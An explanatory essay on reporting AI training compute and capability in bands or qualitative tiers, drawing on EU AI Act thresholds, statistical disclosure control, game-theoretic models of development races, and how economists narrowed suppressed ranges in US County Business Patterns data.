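# Reporting AI capability in bands, ranges and qualitative tiers

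## What it means to report a figure in bands

Governments, customers and outside researchers ask AI developers for facts about their models, such as how much computing power went into training, how a model scores on a test, and how much harm it could do. A developer can give an exact figure or coarsen the answer, which means making it less precise but still true. The coarser answer may be a band, which is a numerical interval containing the true value, or a qualitative tier, which is a named level such as "High" based on a description or test result rather than a number. The case for coarsening is that an official often needs to know only whether a model is above or below a threshold, while a competitor could use the exact figure. Whether a band tells the official enough without helping the competitor depends on where its edges lie and what the competitor already knew.

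### One training run, five reports

Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words it trains on. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses a common rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token. Six times 400 billion times 10 trillion gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of almost the same size, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

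One legal line matters here. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by presumption as having "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The company could report its run in any of these ways:

| Form of report | What the company writes | Values that remain possible | Top divided by bottom |
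|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| One significant figure | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Order of magnitude | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Wide band | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 100 |
| Tier | "high-impact capabilities" | no numerical limits | none |

For the regulator, the first three are equally good, since every value they allow lies above 10²⁵. The wide band is useless for this purpose because it includes values on both sides of that threshold. An order of magnitude can fail in the same way if the company rounds to the nearest power of ten, because "10²⁵" then covers everything from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company that applies this tier label to its own model has admitted that the model meets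 the definition, and the official needs no FLOP figure. But the official also has no number to check, and the same label will describe a different model next year.

A customer who wants to build a product on the model loses little at any step down the table, because most customers are buying performance on individual tasks, and compute is a poor guide to that, as Erben and colleagues note. Members of the public can see from the tenfold band that the model falls under the stricter EU rules, but they can't follow the industry's growth closely, because two runs in the same band may differ almost tenfold.

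The rival benefits most from precision. If it knows or guesses the parameter count, it can use the rule of thumb to work out the number of tokens. The exact figure gives 10 trillion tokens, which shows how the company balanced model size against data, a design decision it may have paid a lot to get right. One significant figure gives 6.3 to 10.4 trillion. The tenfold band gives 4.2 to 42 trillion, a range the rival could probably have guessed. The tier reveals nothing about tokens, but it does show that the company places its own model level with the best.

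Even an "exact" compute figure is less precise than it looks. An engineer can calculate operations from parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ by one method could easily be 3.4 × 10²⁵ by the other. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that no method of measuring compute is universally agreed on, and that companies do not necessarily track the exact amount. Until regulators fix a counting method, a second significant figure mostly reflects the company's choice of method.

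### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators ask for compute figures because compute is the input they can count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as three technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control, whereas compute needs physical chips, and outsiders can measure and verify it. The paper also lists the leakage of sensitive commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute.

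Training compute is statistically linked to capability. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, larger training runs correlated with lower loss, meaning fewer and smaller errors in predicting the next token. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The link between training compute and capability has been weakening, partly because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains increasingly come from refinement after the main training run and from letting models use more computing power when they answer, although bigger initial runs still help. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts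 of existing ones, but still describes thresholds as a useful first screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people adopt a model.

If compute predicts risk only loosely, an official learns little more about risk from an exact figure than from a band, while a rival still learns more about the company's budget and training recipe. This is a good argument for banding compute in particular, though banding does not make compute a better proxy for risk.

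### The statistician's version of the problem

Statistical offices have dealt with this conflict for decades, because they collect figures from businesses under a promise of confidentiality and then have to publish something useful. Their methods are called statistical disclosure control, and *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms. The respondent is the person or business that supplied the data. The intruder is a reader who tries to work out a confidential value from the published data. For business data, the handbook's usual intruder is a competitor or someone else who knows the industry well. Disclosure happens when the intruder learns something new about the respondent from the release, and a close estimate can count.

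An office therefore weighs disclosure risk against utility, the value of the data to honest users. Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008), including a co-author at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, observe in *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality* that agencies often "perturb, coarsen or swap" values before release. They add that any reduction in risk also reduces utility.

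AI reporting is an unusual case of disclosure control, much of which aims to stop readers from connecting a record with a name. An AI developer signs its report, so the name is already public and only the value can stay hidden.

The main tools carry over easily to the run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

- Grouping into classes replaces the value with the class that contains it, here 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The handbook's term is global recoding.
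- Top-coding lumps together everything above a limit, as in "more than 10²⁵ FLOP". The result is an open-ended top band, with a lower limit and no upper one.
- Rounding gives 2 × 10²⁵. If readers know the rounding rule, this is a band under another name.
- Suppression withholds the value altogether.
- Added noise shifts the value by a random amount, so that the company might publish 2.9 × 10²⁵.

Adding noise differs from the other methods because it makes the published number false. This is tolerable in a table of thousands of firms, where the errors largely cancel out, but not in a single company's legal declaration, where noise could make a run just under a threshold appear to be over it.

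Hundepool and colleagues also warn that grouping a continuous quantity into classes very often loses more information than users can accept, because they can no longer do ordinary arithmetic with it. This would be a problem for an agency adding up all the training compute in a country, but not for an official comparing one model with one threshold.

### Two yardsticks

Regulatory usefulness is how far a report lets a regulator make the decision it was collected for. A band is as useful as the exact figure if the regulator would make the same decision with either. The band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is enough to decide whether the run in the example crosses the present EU line. It would still be enough if the EU raised the line to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because the new line would be the band's upper edge.

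They also discuss a moving threshold, for instance one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. The same bands are too wide for this rule. If the regulator knows only that the largest run lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, the threshold lies somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and the regulator can't tell whether 2.4 × 10²⁵ is above it. So whether a band is adequate depends on the decision it is used for, and can change when the rule changes.

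Competitive signal is what a rival learns that it did not already know, so it needs a different test, which is how much the band reduces the rival's prior uncertainty. An example from the handbook shows why what the rival already knows matters. A statistical office publishes a total of 100,000 for a group of firms, of which the largest contributed 50,000 and the second largest 49,000. Most readers can infer little about either firm from the total. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

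Statistical offices use the prior-posterior, or (p,q), rule to decide whether publishing a figure would reveal too much. If an intruder can estimate the value to within q per cent before publication and to within p per cent afterwards, the ratio p/q measures the information gain. A smaller ratio means a larger gain, and the office treats the figure as confidential if the gain is too large. Estimates of training compute are often uncertain by multiples rather than percentages, so the uncertainty is easier to measure on a logarithmic scale. If the top of a rival's estimated range is R times the bottom before a report and r times the bottom afterwards, the report has removed a share of the uncertainty equal to 1 − log r / log R.

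One rival might already know that the value lies between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, a factor of 10, while another might know that it lies between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁵, a factor of 3.

| Report | Rival with a tenfold range | Rival with a threefold range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | removes 100% | removes 100% |
| One significant figure | leaves a 1.7-fold range, removes 78% | leaves a 1.7-fold range, removes 54% |
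| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | leaves an 8-fold range, removes 10% | leaves the threefold range, removes nothing |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | leaves the tenfold range, removes nothing | leaves the threefold range, removes nothing |

The better-informed rival learns nothing from the tenfold band because its own range of estimates already fell entirely within that band, so the company would gain no advantage over that rival by keeping the band secret.

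These results depend on where the rival's range lies. If the first rival had believed the value was between 0.25 and 2.5 × 10²⁵, the lower edge of the band would have narrowed that range to 1 to 2.5 × 10²⁵, removing 60% of the uncertainty. A tenfold band can reveal a lot when one of its edges falls in the middle of what a rival thought possible. Unfortunately, a legal threshold is a natural place for an edge, and the company cannot know every rival's starting range.

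### Why bands for compute go up by ratio

Bands could also have equal widths, say 10²⁵ FLOP each. The bottom band would then run from zero to 10²⁵ and contain nearly every small model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as an indicative sign that a model is general-purpose. That is roughly what a model with one billion parameters needs, and a hundredth of the band's upper limit. A run of 5.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however, would fall between 50 and 51 × 10²⁵, so readers would know its compute to within 2%. Equal widths would therefore hide little about the largest runs, whose developers presumably have the most to protect.

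Hundepool and colleagues describe the same fault in added noise. Noise of a fixed size distorts small values heavily and large ones hardly at all, so it gives little protection to big firms, which are the easiest to recognise. One remedy is to multiply each value by a random factor instead of adding a random amount. Tenfold bands also scale with the value, so every run is hidden within the same proportional range.

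Compute suits bands that each span a constant factor, such as ten, better than bands of equal width. Estimation methods disagree by a factor rather than by a fixed number of operations, and compute also grows by multiplication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that significant gains in performance have come with order-of-magnitude increases in training, so a tenfold step roughly matches a difference that an official might care about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the frontier crosses a tenfold band in about 20 months, whether the band starts at 10²⁵ or at 10²⁷. If the bands had equal widths, the frontier would cross each one faster than the last, until the bands hid almost nothing about the exact figure.

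None of this requires each band to span a factor of ten. Threefold bands would have the same advantages of being proportional, but a band from 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ would remove about half of the first rival's uncertainty, whereas the tenfold band removed a tenth.

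## How knowing a rival's position changes a race

A report that clearly reveals a developer's position can slow a race or intensify it. A rival that learns it and the developer are far apart has less reason to hurry, but one that learns they are almost level may cut back on safety to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races, but most of their models compare full knowledge of a rival's position with none, whereas a band gives partial knowledge.

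### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity, so at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

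In that model the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argued that research involves luck. They kept most of the model, applied it to two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and gave the weaker performer a chance. If kᵢ and kⱼ are the two performances, then

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

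The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 62% at m = 5 and 73% at m = 10. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, which is the earlier model.

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers don't know which route will work, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much sooner extra effort would produce a weapon. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining time accurately. Training a larger version of a familiar kind of language model looks more like iteration, which would make decisiveness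 high, but that is a guess.

### What each racer knows

Both papers compare three cases. In the first, neither racer knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, when they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Such a racer is as likely to be behind as ahead and can't tell whether cutting safety would help it, so it takes few risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that this case is always at least as safe as the second.

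In the second case, each racer knows its own capability but not its rival's. Strong racers choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, while weak racers take more risks. A disaster is therefore likely only when a weak racer wins, which happens in a fully decisive race only if both racers are weak.

In the third case both capabilities are public, and only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader in a fully decisive race is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it roughly an s − Δ chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − η)s, where η is enmity. The laggard does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/η, so the leader can't choose more safety than that without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. With enmity at 0.9, the leader can choose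 a safety level of up to 50% if its lead is 0.45, but only 10% if its lead is 0.09.

For two racers in a fully decisive race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Capabilities unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

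Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information raises the danger, and the first column supports this, since ignorance is safest in every row. But developers already know their own capabilities, so a regulator can realistically choose only between keeping that information private and making it public. Which of these is safer varies from row to row.

### Why a decisive race makes openness riskier

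When rivals learn each other's positions, those who are far apart relax and those who are close cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is riskier while decisiveness (m) is below 6, and public information becomes riskier at that point. "Highly decisive" may overstate this threshold, since a lead of 0.1 at m = 6 wins only about 65% of the time. The added risk from openness doesn't keep growing with decisiveness. At these values, the two cases are equally risky again when decisiveness is unlimited, as the middle row of the table shows.

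The effect of decisiveness, m, is clearest when two rivals are exactly level. If one of them lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4. With enmity η, winning is worth ηs more to it than losing, so the expected gain is mηsδ/4. The expected loss is δ/2, because the chance of disaster rises by δ in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(ηm). With enmity at 0.9, level rivals choose full safety at m = 2, about 44% at m = 5, 22% at m = 10 and 11% at m = 20.

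As decisiveness falls, rivals who can see that they are evenly matched quickly become careful. Rivals who have to guess change their behaviour more slowly, because a weak racer still expects to meet a stronger one and so still sees a reason to gamble. In a highly decisive race with a wide range of capabilities, public information is dangerous more often than private information. Public information is dangerous when the rivals happen to be close in capability, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ as the range widens. The danger from private information arises when both racers are weak, which becomes less likely faster, in proportion to 1/μ².

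Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without showing the missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Credible disclosure might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them to fit its categories and nobody can observe m or enmity directly. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

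### Two bands instead of a figure

Neither paper works out what happens when racers report their capability in bands. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could make information about capability "uncertain and fuzzy", but they do not develop the idea. A simple example, which is not from either paper, gives some idea of what bands would do. Suppose two racers have positions between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each reports only whether it is in the lower or upper half. The race counts as close if the gap between them is under 0.1.

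| What an observer knows | Chance that the race is close |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Both racers report the same band | 36% |
| They report different bands | 2% |
| Exact positions | 0% or 100% |

Learning that two racers share a band nearly doubles the chance of a close race, and learning that they are in different bands almost rules one out. But with only two bands, racers who really are close never learn it for certain. Narrower bands would reduce this uncertainty, since with ten bands, a shared band would prove that the gap was under 0.1.

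Reporting in bands works worst near the edge between two bands. A racer at 0.45 initially sees a 20% chance that its rival is within 0.1. When it learns that the rival is in the upper band, it lowers this estimate to 10%, because only positions from 0.50 to 0.55 are now close enough. If the rival is at 0.51, the report has made the racer less worried about a close race even though it is in one. The racer has also learned that it is behind, which it previously thought was only 55% likely.

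Giving racers less precise information about each other's capability does not automatically make a race safer. Suppose the race is fully decisive and enmity is 1. If the racers know the exact figures, the leader's safety equals its lead. If they know only that they share a band, the private case applies again, on a scale half as long. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the winner's safety is then half its distance above the bottom of the band.

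| Positions | Winner's safety with exact figures | Winner's safety with a shared band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.48 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.05 and 0.45 | 40% | 22.5% |
| Average of all pairs sharing a band | 17% | 17% |

The band makes the nearly level pair much more careful, but it makes the widely separated pair less careful, because the stronger racer no longer knows how secure its lead is. On average the two effects cancel exactly, and at enmity 0.9 exact figures are about one percentage point safer. A regulator most worried about dead heats might still prefer the band. The formula doesn't apply when the racers report different bands, because each then faces a different range of possible rivals, so the overall effect of two bands on risk is still unknown. In a less decisive race there is less reason to use bands, because knowing a rival's exact position is then safer than guessing it.

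### Rivals who assume the worst

The illustration assumes that a racer treats every position within a band as equally likely, but a nervous racer might plan for the top of the band. A racer at 0.45 who learns that its rival is in the "upper band" and assumes the worst will imagine that rival at 1, more than half the scale ahead. An open-ended top band is worse in this respect because it sets no limit on how far ahead a racer can imagine its rival to be. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat uncertainty about German progress as part of the reason the US government favoured speed over safety.

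Models differ on what a racer far behind its rival would do. In the public case of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such a racer has little to gain from cutting safety. But they also cite a dynamic model in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants in a repeated game chose unsafe development more readily when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and that they also reacted to their rivals' earlier moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and each unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. These games are simplified, and the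 participants were not running AI companies. Still, if falling behind prompts risky behaviour, a band edge just above a racer's own position is badly placed, because a racer that only suspected it was behind will know it is when a rival is reported in the higher band.

### Progress shows up in other reports

The race models represent each side's capability as a single number. Real developers differ in compute, data, algorithms and staff, and a rival can learn about a lead from a report on something else. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, for instance by prompting them to patch software. It contains no performance figures, but more advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival can infer that the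 laboratory has probably made progress.

Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

In Ding's model, advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they hold back warnings more often. In a worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. A rival who sees a warning puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 60%, and speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, through a channel the rival cannot see, the rival speeds up after only 8% of warnings, and the warnings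 reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much. The exact numbers depend on values that Ding picked for the example, but the mechanism matters for bands, because a developer that gives only a rough compute figure hides very little if it then publishes a detailed account of what its newest model can do.

A rival may also respond to news by changing what it works on. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms that can either develop a product with existing methods or first look for a faster one. When research progress is public and the search is moderately difficult, a firm that sees its rival find the faster method stops searching and develops the product with the old one. If firms can patent the faster method, they conceal it when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that secretly used a method before another firm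 patented it. This suggests that the developers with the most at stake will press hardest for vague reporting, regardless of its effect on safety.

Some recent work on contests considers partial disclosure. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) finds that in its benchmark model, effort is always highest under either full disclosure or none. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) looks at teams that compete in a series of battles. When additional effort becomes steadily harder, hiding earlier results yields at least as much expected output as revealing them all. Both papers are about how hard competitors work, not how much safety they give up. But they suggest that a band is more likely to be a compromise between full disclosure and none than an improvement on both.

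### When rivals meet again and again

In a single race, hiding how close rivals are may keep them from speeding up. In a long race, rivals may also want to hold each other to a slower pace, so each needs to see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by moving no faster than safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

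Pacing, in which firms advance no faster than safety research, can break down if a firm can speed up unseen. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed and rivals see a firm's progress only after a year. A firm that races for that year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk of disaster is low enough, firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay. At risk levels in between, they can sustain it only when the delay is short.

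Reporting in bands creates this kind of delay, because a firm that speeds up stays in the same reported band until it crosses the upper edge. At its present pace, the frontier takes about 20 months to cross a tenfold compute band. This delay is the strongest reason to doubt that less information is safer.

But faster news can sometimes make it harder for rivals to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop for good but learn late that a rival has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, but faster news tempts each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a further improvement can restore it.

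Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by having an evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside the company and track internal models before release. If the evaluator saw exact figures but told rivals only whether each firm had kept to the agreed speed, rivals would hear of a breach promptly without learning how close the race is.

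## How published ranges in US employment statistics were narrowed

Readers can often narrow a reported band by using other published facts to rule out part of it. In the race examples, each band was assumed to stay as wide as the company reported it. Economists have narrowed published ranges on a very large scale in US employment statistics.

### Letters in place of numbers

County Business Patterns is an annual series from the US Census Bureau that covers most private employers in nearly 1,000 industries. For each county, it gives the number of establishments, how many people they employed in the week of March 12, and their payroll. An establishment is a single physical location, such as a shop or factory. The bureau publishes the same figures for each state and the whole country, and these totals later made much of the narrowing possible.

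Federal law bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would disclose the operations of an individual employer. If a county has only one sawmill, publishing the county's sawmill employment would reveal that firm's employment. For decades the bureau withheld such counts and printed a zero with a letter indicating a range. "A" stood for 0 to 19 employees, "B" for 20 to 99, "C" for 100 to 249, and so on up to "M" for 100,000 or more. *1.5 Million Missing Numbers* (Isserman and Westervelt, 2006) puts the number of withheld counts in the 2002 data at 1.5 million, or two in three. The share was higher in rural areas.

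These gaps were a serious problem for anyone studying local economies. In *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (2020), Eckert, Fort and colleagues added up the lowest and then the highest employment that the county data allowed. In most years the two national totals were 20 to 40 million workers apart. The difference was much larger in 2011, 2013 and 2015, when a few counts carried the letter M, a band with no upper limit. The economists set the limit at 100 million.

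### Nine establishments in one county

The bureau hid employment but published the number of establishments, which it did not consider sensitive before 2017. It also sorted the establishments by size. Register, Lambert and colleagues (2012), in *Imputation of Suppressed CBP Employment Records*, show how a reader could use this information to narrow the published range. In their example, the utilities sector in one county has nine establishments and the letter B, which stands for 20 to 99 employees.

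| Size of establishment | Number | Fewest workers | Most workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 workers | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 to 9 workers | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 to 19 workers | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| All nine | 9 | 22 | 56 |

The band narrows from 20–99 employees to 22–56, which cuts its width by 57%, from 79 to 34. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for compute, the reduction is 42%. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the upper end, because nine establishments of these sizes can't employ close to 99 people.

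The general rule is to keep the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. This works only if both sets of limits are right. Eckert and colleagues found that in the files, the ranges calculated from establishment sizes often didn't overlap with the ranges given by the letters, so they left establishment sizes out of their method and relied on totals.

### Working down from the totals

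In the 2010 data for Autauga County, Alabama, the bureau published a combined count of 33 employees for forestry, fishing and agricultural services, and a count of 27 for forestry and logging. It withheld the count for agricultural services and published only the letter A, which stands for 0 to 19 employees. The county had no other industry in the combined category, so the withheld count had to be 6 (33 minus 27).

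By 2010 the bureau was also adding random noise to its figures, so the two published numbers could each be wrong by up to 2%. Eckert and colleagues allowed for this and got a range of 4.7 to 7.3. Subtraction therefore reduced the possible whole numbers from the twenty in the band to 5, 6 and 7.

Usually several counts under the same total are missing, so subtraction alone can't recover them. But each missing count still limits the others. Suppose a state has 100 workers in an industry, spread over three counties whose counts are all hidden. Two counties have the letter A, which means at most 19 workers each, and the third has the letter B, which means 20–99. The first two can have at most 38 workers together, so the third must have at least 62, and its range narrows to 62–99. That new lower limit may also narrow the range for a related industry in the same county.

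Isserman and Westervelt applied this reasoning to the whole country. They first used the industry and geographical totals to find the narrowest possible range for each hidden number. Then they picked an estimate within each range and repeatedly adjusted all the estimates to meet millions of adding-up conditions. For this second stage they used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and gradually tightens the rule for keeping them. The method satisfies the conditions only approximately. When Eckert and colleagues programmed it, it did not reach an exact solution in reasonable time for any year.

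Their alternative was a linear program, a standard way of finding the best solution when all the conditions are sums and limits. It has these steps:

1. Combine the county, state and national files, and give every count a lower and an upper limit. For a published count, the two limits are the same number. For a hidden count, they come from the letter.
2. Require detailed industries to add up to the broader industry above them. Bakeries and other food producers in a county, for instance, must add up to its food manufacturing.
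3. Require counties to add up to their state, and states to the nation, within each industry.
4. Among all the sets of numbers that meet these conditions, choose the one whose values are closest to the midpoints of their bands, measured by the sum of the distances.

With x as the estimate for one count, the last step minimises

Σ |x − (lower limit + upper limit)/2|

over all counts at once. One year's data has between 5 and 7 million unknowns, and a computing cluster at Yale solved each year in about 20 minutes. For data before 1998 the authors loosened the second condition, because the bureau could sometimes place an establishment in a broad industry but not in a detailed one.

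In 14 of the 40 years examined, no set of numbers met every condition, so at least one figure or letter in the bureau's published tables had to be wrong. For those years, the researchers widened the limits by the smallest total amount that made a solution possible. The median correction was 10 workers.

### How good the estimates are

Most of Eckert and colleagues' estimates lie at the midpoints of their bands, and 10% to 20% lie at a lower or upper limit. A midpoint estimate adds little information, because the method uses the midpoint whenever the totals permit. The totals still correct a large error, since using midpoints for every hidden count would have overstated the national workforce by 13 million on average, or by 6 million if the three years with the letter M are left out.

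The county estimates matched the official national totals exactly up to 1997, fell about 1% short until 2002, and were within half a percent after that. This mostly confirms that the arithmetic works, since the method forces the numbers to add up. After 2002, the estimates also had a correlation above 99.5% with WholeData, a dataset that other researchers had built using Isserman and Westervelt's method. But that figure includes the counts the bureau had published, where the two datasets were bound to agree, and both methods rely on the same totals.

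A better test requires knowing the true values, so Register and colleagues created artificial employment data, hid a growing share of it at random, and tried to recover the hidden numbers. Every method they tested was more accurate than using the midpoint of the range. But the Census Bureau did not hide counts at random, so the results may not apply to its data.

Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022), in *Measurement error in US regional economic data*, had access to federal records with nothing withheld. They found that filled-in data sets of this kind understated statistical effects by about 31% in comparisons of places at one time, and by 50% in studies that followed places over several years. Results based on the more detailed estimates were not generally reliable.

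Economists still use filled-in data. Isserman and Westervelt put their estimates online, and the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research supplies WholeData on request. Register and colleagues noted that sellers charged more for filled-in data than many research budgets could afford. Works citing *Imputing Missing Values* include a 2024 article on corporate concentration in the *American Economic Review* and a US Department of Agriculture paper on COVID-19 in meatpacking. A citation doesn't prove that a researcher used the estimates, but there is clearly demand for them.

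Eckert and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that their estimates are the true figures, and add that they reveal nothing about the identity of firms. The warning is fair for the estimates, but a competitor would be more interested in the upper and lower limits. If the totals leave only 5, 6 or 7 as possible values, the competitor knows the true figure to within a narrow range, whichever value the program picks. Someone who works in a county's timber trade would also already know who else works in it.

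### What the Census Bureau changed

From 2007 the bureau multiplied each establishment's figures by a random factor before adding them up, and labeled each published count by how much this had changed it. The Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* defines "low noise" as a change of less than 2% and "high noise" as a change of 5% or more. The bureau still gave ranges for withheld counts, and the Autauga example shows that a small amount of noise did little to protect those counts.

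From the 2017 data onwards, the bureau omitted every combination of county and industry with fewer than three establishments. Previously a reader could see that a county had two sawmills, though the number of workers was hidden. With the entry gone, a reader couldn't tell whether the county had two sawmills or none. Eckert and colleagues acknowledged that this made it impossible to apply their method directly. From 2018 the bureau also replaced the ranges with noisy counts. These changes removed the information needed to narrow the ranges, whether or not the economists' work prompted them.

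In June 2026 the policy turned back towards ranges. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise in all new Census Bureau statistics. It made coarsening, such as rounding, grouping and ranges, the preferred method and allowed suppression only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, but the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas.

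The Association of Public Data Users argued in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. As of August 2026, the Census Bureau had not decided how to protect County Business Patterns. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the bureau was considering giving some users more detailed access than others. If it brings back ranges and keeps publishing exact totals, readers will again be able to use the totals to narrow the ranges.

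### When only a few firms report

Small groups are hard to protect even without bands. In the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* (2026), a former Census Bureau economist gives the example of breweries. If a county has two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the published total to learn how many the other employs. If it has twenty, the bureau can publish a total with a little noise added, which is still useful and doesn't reveal any one brewery's number.

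Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so published totals could reveal individual companies' figures. Noise is unsuitable for these companies' signed legal declarations, so regulators have to rely mainly on bands and suppression.

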